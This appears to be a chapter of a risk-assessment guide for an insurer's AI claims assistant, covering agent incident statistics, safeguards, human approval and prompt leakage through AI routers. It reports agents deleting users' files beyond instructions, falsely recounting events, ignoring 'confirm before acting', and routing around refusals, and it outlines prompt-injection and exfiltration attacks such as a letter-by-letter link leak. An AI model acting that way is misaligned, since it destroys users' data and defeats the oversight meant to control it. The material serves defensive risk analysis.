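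They sorted the causes into three groups. Many reports had causes in more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Reports | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | 58% | An agent asked to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code |
| Harness | 218 | 75% | A filter blocked one delete command but not the many others with the same effect |
| User review | 105 | 36% | A user had switched off all approval prompts |

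Within the first group, 130 reports involved a wrong action by the model and only 21 involved prompt injection. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" also stands for that directory on many systems. Another 56 reports involved instructions that the model didn't follow. In 28 of these, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's input when it shortened a long conversation, so the model could no longer follow it.

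In the user-review group, 80 reports involved automatic approval and 31 involved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. The next section covers why people approve such prompts and when their approval is meaningful.

Among reports that gave enough detail, 40% described data that the user could not fully recover. Among reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% said it carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% said it gave a false account of events. An insurer should therefore not rely on the assistant's own messages to find out that something has gone wrong, when the bank's record of payments is better evidence.

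These figures count reports, and nobody knows how many sessions went well. The mix of causes is also uncertain. People posting on a software issue page are likely to blame the software, which may inflate the harness's share. The 21 reports of prompt injection may be an undercount, because victims often don't notice silent theft. The researchers labelled 100 reports themselves, then had an AI agent label the full set and reviewed its work. Even so, reported wrong actions outnumber reported prompt injections by about six to one, and mistakes would be a minor problem only if a great deal of theft went unreported.

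### Limits in software and models that refuse

There are two broad ways to prevent harmful actions. One is to make them impossible or reversible with narrow credentials, caps, sandboxes (closed-off areas in which a program runs) and undo functions. The other is to have a model recognise and refuse them, either by training the agent's own model to do this or by adding a second model that judges each action.

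Early results for the second approach were poor. In October 2025, 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. By repeatedly adjusting their attacks, the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, according to *New prompt injection papers*. Participants in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12.

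More recent results are better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that sends each tool call through a classifier instead of asking the user. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* discusses two tests of auto mode that Anthropic published in August 2026. In one, auto mode would have blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. In the other, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded.

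Zero successes in 720 attempts is impressive, but it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% even if the attempts were independent. They were 72 scenarios run ten times each, so the true rate for new scenarios of the same kind could be as high as about 4%. Real attackers also look for whatever works instead of choosing at random.

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger did find attacks that worked in three or four runs out of five, as Crosley (2026) reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The samples are tiny, but an attacker needs only one that works reliably. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, found that it missed a considerably larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't monitor file edits. The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so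 it was bound to be harder than everyday use.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation. He thinks auto mode couldn't catch a case in which an agent follows a software package's instructions to download some files before running a test, and the download program steals data. Each step looks like routine work. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

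Limits in software can fail too. Anthropic's Claude chatbot could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on pages it had already opened. This rule was meant to stop attackers from getting Claude to put private data into an address. Ayush Paul got around it by building a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and having Claude spell out the user's name one link at a time. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting Claude follow links from pages it had opened.

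Paul's attack worked because of one rule that engineers could find and remove. But when a model wrongly approves an action, there is often no such rule, and a reworded attack may also work.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also gives the agent a list of what each command changed and lets it undo those changes. To measure how well undo works, they set 11 tasks in which an ordinary command, such as one that checks code for errors, also secretly deleted or overwrote files.

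Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but no file was lost at that point because the user still had to decide whether to keep them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), but with YoloFS it needed the user's attention less than half as often.

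The researchers designed both the system and the tasks, and the projects had at most 41 lines of code, so results in a large company could be worse. Undo also can't protect a secret once someone has read it. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files, which gives some of the work of supervising the agent back to the user.

The insurer can apply this idea to payments. Its bank sends them at 6 p.m., so every payment could remain a proposal until then, and software could compare the day's list with the claims. A letter to a claimant could wait ten minutes before it goes out. Some actions, such as an advance payment for an urgent operation, can't wait, so the insurer needs a different limit for them.

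Strict limits also have drawbacks. Poorly suited sandboxes were a factor in 41 of the 290 reports, some because they blocked legitimate work and others because they left the files inside them unprotected. When a sandbox blocks too much, repeated requests to work outside it lead people to turn it off. One user disabled a protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

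The insurer should use software to cap its losses and the model's judgement to reduce how often losses approach that cap. A cap cannot determine whether a claimant is owed €380, so a good model is still valuable for claims below it. But an insurer that relied on the model alone would have no upper limit on its losses.

### The worst credible loss of the payment tool

The worst credible loss from a repeated action is the number of actions per hour, times the largest loss from each, times the hours until someone stops it. In an example with invented figures, a fault or a planted instruction makes the assistant issue wrong payments of €2,000 at 30 an hour, the fastest rate the payment software accepts. The accounts team notices and stops it after six hours, so the worst credible loss is €360,000.

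30 × €2,000 × 6 = €360,000

Each of the changes below reduces that loss, but each has a drawback.

| Change | Largest loss | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | €360,000 | None |
| Stop it after one hour | €60,000 | Someone has to watch payments all day |
| Limit each payment to €500 | €90,000 | Clerks have to pay larger claims themselves |
| Limit each day's total to €50,000 | €50,000 | Valid payments stop too once the total reaches the limit |

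The daily limit is the only one of these measures that contains losses even if nobody notices a problem until evening. It has to be high enough for ordinary business. If the assistant usually makes 100 payments a day, averaging €300, it pays out €30,000, so a limit of €50,000 would allow for a busy day. When payments reach the limit, clerks need another way to pay urgent claims, because delaying those claims would also cause losses.

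An automatic alarm can speed up detection without a person watching a screen. The assistant normally pays out about €3,750 an hour over an eight-hour day. An alarm set at €10,000 an hour would go off within about ten minutes of the fault, after five wrong payments.

A slower fault could stay below both the alarm and the daily limit. Five wrong payments a day would add €10,000 to the usual €30,000, and would cost €300,000 over the 30 days before they showed up in the monthly accounts. To catch such errors, the insurer has to check a sample of payments against the policy every day.

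Stopping a fault can also take time after someone notices it. OpenAI warns that ending an agent's task may leave a credential valid in another service, while cancelling the credential may not stop work already under way. If the accounts team needed two more hours to find someone who could do both, the original loss would rise from €360,000 to €480,000. The insurer can rehearse the shutdown to find out how long it takes.

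The same calculation works for data, with files in place of euros. A tool that can email ten medical files an hour could disclose 60 in six hours. A cap of ten files a day would prevent 50 of those disclosures but still allow the first ten.

### Signs that an action is critical

An action deserves a place near the top of the list if any of these is true:

- It takes effect before a person or an independent rule has another chance to stop it.
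- Nobody can undo it, or undoing it depends on a stranger's goodwill.
- One call affects many people, or nothing limits the number of calls.
- It can put private text where an outsider could read it, including in a record inside the company's own systems.
- It can change permissions, limits or the settings of a safeguard.
- Text from outside can influence it, and its credential has more rights than the person who wrote the text.
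- The only thing limiting it is a sentence in the prompt. To check this, the insurer can delete that sentence in a test copy, request a payment above the limit, and see whether anything else rejects it.

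## When human approval counts as a safeguard

The simplest way to further limit the assistant's payments is to have a clerk approve each one. This step justifies a lower rating for the payment tool only if the clerk would actually refuse a harmful request, because a clerk who approves everything delays each payment by a few seconds without reducing the risk. An analyst who finds the step on the map will probably lower the rating simply because a person approves the payments.

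For an approval step to count as a safeguard, all of these should be true:

- The software holds the action until the reviewer answers, then carries out exactly what she approved.
- She can see what the action will lead to, which may depend on earlier steps.
- She has the knowledge and the time to judge it.
- Requests are rare enough for her to read them.
- Refusing costs her nothing, and a refusal ends the matter.

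An instruction in the prompt to ask first doesn't prevent the assistant from acting without approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Even when the software enforces approval, the action carried out can differ from the one the reviewer saw. If someone changes the claimant's bank account after a clerk approves a payment, the software must ask the clerk again before the bank sends the money.

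The approver's lack of knowledge is a particular problem at the insurer. The obvious person to approve a payment is the clerk who requested it, and she may already have accepted the assistant's wrong answer. She needs to check the payment against a source the assistant didn't supply, such as the products team's own copy of the policy terms.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission requests, nearly all of them harmless, tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. In the largest test so far, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50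 or more requests.

Fatigue explains only part of this, since the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even when they had seen few requests. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing such requests with automated review. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve about half or more of them.

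Approval rates alone are much weaker evidence, because most requests are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click without reading. But if 3 requests in 600 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve the other 597, or 99.5%.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Most looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). These answers are self-reported, and volunteers for such a survey may care more about permissions than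 most users do, so actual attention is probably lower.

Some interviewees gave up on checking because of time pressure. One had three hours left to deliver some work and described generating the code without reading any of it. At the insurer, a clerk who refuses a payment has to settle the claim by hand, so a manager who counts settled claims per hour penalises refusals, perhaps without realising it.

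A refusal may also achieve little. After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by a different route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If a clerk refuses a payment of €1,800 because the policy doesn't cover the treatment, the software should also block two payments of €900 for that treatment.

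### Reviewing 600 requests a day

Suppose the assistant makes 600 requests a day, counting letters and changes to records as well as payments, and 3 of them are harmful. Reviewers who must answer all 600 catch 20% of the harmful ones, so an average of 2.4 a day get through.

Suppose software sends the 60 riskiest requests to human reviewers and carries out the other 540 without approval. If all 3 harmful requests are among the 60 and reviewers catch 80% of them, only 0.6 a day get through on average.

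harmful requests that pass = harmful requests × (1 − share selected × share caught)

| Requests shown | Harmful ones among them | Share of these caught | Harmful requests that pass each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 of 3 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 60 | 3 of 3 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 60 | 2 of 3 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 60 | 3 of 3 | 20% | 2.4 |

(All figures are invented.)

The number falls to 0.6 only if the selection misses none of the harmful requests. If it misses one of the three, 1.4 get through. Selecting requests is still better than showing everything, unless the selection misses more than three-quarters of the harmful ones.

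The software will probably miss some harmful requests, because anyone trying to get a payment past the reviewers has a reason to make it look ordinary. If the software selects payments above €500 for review, a fraudster can claim €490. The insurer can look for misses by checking a random sample of the other 540 requests. But if it checks 30 a day and the software misses one harmful request a day, the insurer will find one only about every 18 days. Finding none in two weeks is therefore weak evidence that the software isn't missing any.

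If reviewers are no more careful with the short list, the insurer saves a lot of work but prevents no more harm, as the last row of the table shows. A shorter list could help, because reviewers with 100 minutes a day can spend 100 seconds on each of 60 requests but only 10 seconds on each of 600. Still, Anthropic's testers did badly even before they had seen many requests, so a shorter list alone is unlikely to raise the catch rate from 20% to 80%.

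Even an inattentive reviewer can limit the damage from a fault that repeats. Without approval, the payment tool could send €360,000 in six hours. If a clerk has a 20% chance of refusing each wrong payment of €2,000, and the first refusal shuts the tool down, an average of four payments get through, worth €8,000. This assumes each decision is independent. In practice, a clerk who approves the first payment because it looks genuine will probably approve the next ones for the same reason.

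### Showing what an action leads to

A reviewer can read a whole request and still miss the harm, because the harm may depend on something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer can't tell from the request that it breaks the user's restriction.

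The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each on requests like this, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
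| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. People did best with the version that stated the combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, but its advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

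Fuller prompts take about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 600 requests a day would take five and a half hours, while 60 would take 33 minutes. The insurer can therefore use fuller prompts only if it shows few of them.

With the best prompt, people caught about 76% of the harmful requests, close to the 80% in the insurer's example. But half of the requests they saw were harmful, which gave them good reason to be suspicious, while only one in twenty of the insurer's 60 requests would be harmful. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, so 80% is probably optimistic for the insurer.

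They also tested the software that supplies these statements. It records what the agent actually did and treats any new file as possibly containing whatever the agent read to make it. Before a consequential action, it compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". When it blocked actions marked "violation" or "unknown" without asking anyone, attack runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed only 4 fewer of 120 harmless tasks.

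This makes a strong case for letting software decide whatever it can, though the result depends on complete records. When the records had gaps, the software missed more violations, and blocking every "unknown" case meant that only 76.7% of harmless tasks were completed. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person with a note of what evidence is missing. Reviewers would then spend their limited attention on cases the software can't decide.

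### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce the number of requests is to let people decide in advance what an agent may do. In August 2026, Yan compared this with two alternatives in a study of 113 adults in the United States who did not work in software. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and the wrap-up afterwards. The tasks required 11 of the actions, while the other 7, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

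One group approved or refused every action. Another answered only the requests that a model passed on to it. The remaining participants wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
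| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests answered, on average | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not clearly save time.

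The rules failed mainly because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the person. People who wrote rules then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered every request. Yan's design can't show why the rates differed, but people who had just written rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the dangerous cases. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups did.

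An unrequested action isn't necessarily harmful. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of it. Nothing real was at stake. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar in the initial random sample.

The automated review group is a useful test of the insurer's plan to show 60 requests instead of 600. The model forwarded 10 of the 18 actions to people, including all 7 unrequested ones, yet people blocked no more of those 7 than the group that saw all 18 actions. Good selection therefore does not guarantee careful review. A shorter list could still help at 600 requests a day, because 18 in a couple of minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

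An "ask" rule therefore deserves no more credit than the answers people give. A "never" rule works even when nobody is paying attention.

### Choosing an approval design

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. Some ask about every command, and others ask only when an action matches a dangerous pattern or would leave a closed-off area. Users may be able to approve or reject the action, edit it, or choose "always allow". Some prompts show only "Allow this action?", while others show every line that would change in a file. Prompts for single commands are the most common, and they usually show the least information.

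Frequent approval prompts give a person the chance to stop each action, and they don't depend on software to recognise danger. Their main weakness is that people stop reading them or turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and they found only two products that let users narrow it again.

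Approving a whole plan requires one decision, and people seem to take it more seriously than approving single requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, though some of those plan rejections are surely about how to do the work rather than safety. A plan also can't cover what the agent reads later. "Pay the claims that the policy covers" is a sensible plan, but it wouldn't protect the insurer from an instruction in a claimant's letter. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of both the plan and the finished code. The insurer could similarly have someone approve the day's list of payments before the bank sends them.

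A sandbox enforces its limits even when the user is tired. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox with the wrong boundary can also give users false confidence. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that allowed changes to live systems. A sandbox is useful when the claims assistant prepares payments but not when it makes them, because a real payment has to take effect outside the sandbox.

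Automated review can examine every action without tiring. Claude Code's auto mode first allows actions that can't change anything, as well as edits to files in the user's project, which the user can check later. A model then reviews the rest. It first makes a quick decision on each action, leaning towards blocking, then reasons at more length about those it would block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, so neither can lead it to approve an action.

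In tests on real actions inside the company, this process blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to clean up some proposed code changes doesn't authorise overwriting their history. If the 17% miss rate carried over from coding to claims and reviewers caught 80%, the insurer would let through about 1.0 harmful requests a day instead of 0.6.

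Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands that the paid testers had mostly approved. Anthropic also re-examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

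Wang and colleagues argue that automated review can't replace people, because a model lacks information that users haven't stated, and an attack that works on the agent may also work on the model reviewing it. Withholding documents from the reviewing model reduces the second risk but doesn't supply the missing information. In April 2026, they found no product that automatically checked actions against the user's intent. By August, Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most of its plans, and in October it announced auto mode as the default for most Claude apps.

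Users often have little middle ground between these designs. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that they tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on automated review that users could not see into and had little control over. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that its permission settings covered, and users could not approve any in advance. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates.

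An insurer that builds its own assistant can combine the designs. Fixed rules can block payments to unconfirmed accounts and cap the daily total. Automated review can then check everything else and send doubtful cases, each with the relevant line of the policy, to a clerk who did not make the original request.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

Catch rates in these experiments range from about 14% to 76%, so the insurer can't get its own reviewers' catch rate from the literature. It can measure that rate by planting harmful-looking requests that the software will never carry out, about as often as real ones occur. If reviewers refuse 40 out of 50 planted requests, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Planting 50 requests at one per working day would take ten weeks, and until then the analyst has little basis for lowering a rating.

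A reviewer who catches most harmful requests makes harm less frequent but no less severe when it occurs. If the assistant asks to email a diagnosis to a stranger, a reviewer who catches 80% of such requests still approves one in five.

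## Logs as records and as targets

If a reviewer wrongly lets the assistant email a diagnosis to a stranger, the insurer needs its log to find out what the assistant sent, to whom, and why. But the log also contains that diagnosis and thousands of others. The log store can therefore be critical both because losing it would destroy evidence and because a leak would disclose the medical information the insurer is trying to protect.

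### What an AI log holds

An ordinary server log records which computer requested which page, when, and whether the page was delivered. A thief who stole it would learn something about clerks' working hours but very little about claimants. The assistant's log entry for the physiotherapy claim could contain much more.

| Part of the entry | Contents for the physiotherapy claim (invented) |
|---|---|
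| Conversation | The clerk's question and the answer, with the claimant's name and treatment |
| System prompt | The developers' instructions, including when to pay |
| Retrieved documents | The policy terms, an earlier decision and the claimant's letter |
| Tool calls and results | The request for €380, the account number and the bank's reply |
| Pasted material | A hospital report, or the password to a clinic's booking site |

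Developers have good reasons to record this much, such as tracing a wrong answer to the search or the model.

Logging the retrieved documents also lets people get around the access filter. The filter checked each passage against the rights of the clerk who asked, but a developer who searches the log can read what all 400 clerks received. Assuming, for illustration, 2,000 searches a day that each return five passages, the log takes in 10,000 passages a day and 900,000 in 90 days, many of them repeats. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list insiders with access to logs among the possible attackers. They also point out that leaks from logs, memory and document stores need different remedies, so a good access filter on the index doesn't protect the log.

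Passwords in a log can spread the damage to other systems, and they can turn up in unexpected places. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that researchers recovered passwords and access keys from encrypted records of models' hidden reasoning in public logs.

### Where the copies end up

The insurer deletes its own logs after 90 days, but other copies of the same text may last longer.

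| Who or what holds a copy | What it may contain | Effect of the insurer's 90-day deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's log store | Full conversations | Removes them |
| Outside monitoring service | Conversations in which an error occurred | None |
| Router or reseller | Questions, documents and answers | None |
| Model provider | Questions, documents and answers | None |
| Backups | Everything in the log store that day | None until the backup expires |
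| Tuning set | Answers that clerks corrected | None |

A router gives customers one connection to many models and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. A reseller sells access to a model that someone else runs. Each company that handles a request can usually read all of it. tianpan.co's *Sovereignty Collapse* (2026) counts at least four points where a request from an EU resident may come under another country's law, starting with the application's own gateway.

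Default settings can make these copies larger than the original. The listing for Slack's *Router* describes a service from the company Ramp that records inputs, outputs and tool calls by default and keeps them for a year. Turning recording off doesn't delete stored records. If the insurer sent its 2,000 answers a day through such a service, the service would hold 730,000 of them after a year, even if the insurer deleted its own copies after two weeks.

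Courts can also make providers keep data for longer. In June 2025, OpenAI told customers that a court order had made it preserve data they presumed deleted, according to Jalan's *Private Inference vs Cloud AI*. *AI Roundup 144* reports that later that year OpenAI asked a US judge to reverse an order to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs in a copyright case. An insurer can write a deletion date into its contract, but a court order could prevent the provider from meeting it.

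### Two million prompts with fake secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a way to find out where prompts go after they leave the customer. HD Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, which secures industrial systems. From July to November 2026, his team sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone using the secrets. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that the prompts went through OpenRouter, a router that thousands of developers use.

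Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* explains that each prompt carried a one-time web link, a fake login and a real key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The researchers used each secret in only one prompt, so they could tell which prompt, model and route had leaked if someone opened the link or tried the key. They also mapped about 2,000 routes, partly by studying the error messages that companies passed back along the chain. Hundreds of these routes included a system the researchers couldn't identify.

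The team found signs that attackers had compromised at least three companies that run models for others. In the worst case, attackers stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours, then used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The attackers also checked whether the keys gave access to stored files and passwords, and tried to enable AI models, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*.

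The hosting companies didn't know about the breaches until Dragos told them. The companies had processed real customers' requests alongside the test prompts, so the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

Moore noticed that some of the stolen prompts belonged to requests the host had rejected before the model ran. He concluded that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, a promise not to store conversations would not have protected those customers, because the attackers copied the prompts before there was a conversation to store.

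Several resellers in an online marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using ordinary logging functions, without breaking into anything. Moore identified the routes involved by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and tracking which secrets someone later used.

This part of the market can be hard to vet. Willison describes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who offer discounts by pooling access keys from various sources. Some abuse free trials or send requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots.

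Many services offer "zero data retention", a setting or contract under which the provider agrees not to store prompts and answers. Moore found that systems belonging to a Chinese AI developer opened the secret links in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. Privacy settings did not prevent this, and the share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention.

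Moore later identified the developer as MiniMax, according to the Reuters report *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* in The Standard. The links were repeatedly opened from an internet connection in Singapore two to three days after the team sent them. This happened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently.

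One link appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt*, apparently describing the same link, gives the delay as 24 days.

Some of the customers probably didn't know MiniMax was involved. Atlas Cloud, a US company that offers MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid processing in China, but its customers' data could still have been exposed once it reached MiniMax. According to Moore, a privacy flag restricts only the first company that receives the data.

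### How the prompts got out

OpenRouter removed three providers after the experiment. ENTER.CO names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. ENTER.CO also summarises the explanations published by the companies it names. The explanations are useful because they describe different weaknesses.

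| Company | How prompts got out | Would deleting old prompts sooner have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider downloaded stored prompts from June and July | Yes, if the deletion came before the download |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November | Probably not |
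| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November | No |

Of the three companies, only Together AI describes a theft of stored prompts. An insurer that asks its providers only how long they keep data would miss the weaknesses at the other two, so it also needs to know who processes the requests and whether anyone checks where they go. OpenRouter has since withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (addresses at which providers offer models), some of them as a precaution, and plans to keep using Dragos's method to check its providers.

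### What the method cannot show

The experiment can detect a leak only when someone uses the planted key. This matters for the insurer because a thief looking for medical details could read a prompt and have no use for an AWS key. An unused key is therefore weak evidence that a route is safe.

An opened link also doesn't prove that a person read the prompt. MiniMax told Reuters that its security system had collected links from messages and automatically opened some to check for threats. It said it did not retain full conversations and had found no evidence, in the requests it examined, that anyone had disclosed them to third parties. This would explain the regular visits from Singapore fairly well, but MiniMax's statement didn't address how a link ended up in a workplace chat.

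The location of an internet connection doesn't show who is using it. The team noticed unusual activity from the Moscow region involving links sent to MiniMax, but couldn't confirm that anyone there had opened them. Someone also tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but nobody has established who it was or whether they obtained any code.

The experiment also does not provide a leak rate. Dividing 200 stolen keys by two million prompts gives 0.01%, but thefts cluster at particular companies. A breach at one host could expose almost everything a customer sent it during the breach, but nothing sent to other hosts.

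Dragos sells security products, so it benefits from concern about such leaks, but the affected companies' own disclosures support its main findings. An earlier study of 28 paid and 400 free routers found similar problems. Seventeen routers used planted AWS credentials and nine inserted harmful commands into models' replies, according to ThreatCluster's brief summary, *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security*. If the summary is right, the insurer also has to worry about companies along the route changing its answers.

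### The open storage at 302.ai

A log store can also leak without an attacker. In August 2026, Cybernews researchers found a storage area that anyone on the internet could open. It belonged to 302.ai, a Hong Kong-based aggregator that gives its customers access to many companies' models. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, mostly images, video and audio.

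Over 144,000 of the files were chat logs with prompts, replies, times and costs. Some contained birth dates, contact details and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves. About 26,000 archives also held conversation data, including files users had attached. The chat logs made up less than 1% of the files but probably accounted for much of the possible harm, so the size of a data store is a poor guide to its importance.

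The researchers also found exposed customer support chats from a sex doll manufacturer that had built its chatbot on 302.ai. The customers were writing to the manufacturer, just as the insurer's claimants write to the insurer, and may never have heard of 302.ai.

Cybernews found the files on 2 August, notified 302.ai on 11 August and saw that the storage was closed on 8 September. It has no evidence that anyone malicious copied the files. But TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* points out that nobody outside the company knows how long the storage was open or whether others found it first.

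The insurer's log would be a comparable target. Its 180,000 answers outnumber the chat logs exposed at 302.ai, and far more of them concern someone's health.

Such exposures don't appear to be rare. SANS, a security training organisation, writes in a course description that users and organisations accidentally exposed millions of private AI conversations in one year. It lists public share links, browser extensions and API logs among the causes. A course advertisement is weak evidence for the number, but the list is a reminder that conversations can also leak from places people don't usually think of as log stores.

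### What an insurer loses by keeping too little

Keeping no conversations would be the simplest protection, but it also makes misuse harder to investigate. In 2024, several companies had this problem after criminals stole their AWS credentials and used them to run AI models. AWS logs didn't include prompts and answers by default, and none of the companies had turned on full logging, so they couldn't see what the criminals had asked the models to do, according to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024).

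Researchers at Permiso Security then leaked their own test key with logging turned on, and someone began using it within minutes. Over two days the log recorded more than 75,000 successful requests, almost all for sexual role-play, some of it involving child abuse. Without the logged prompts, Permiso would have known that someone was using its account but not that the content was illegal.

Logs matter most when a problem stays hidden for a long time. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that an attacker may have poisoned training data weeks or months before anyone notices odd behaviour. It adds that a vendor's contract may not require the vendor to help with an investigation. The insurer should settle whether the vendor must help before it needs the vendor's records.

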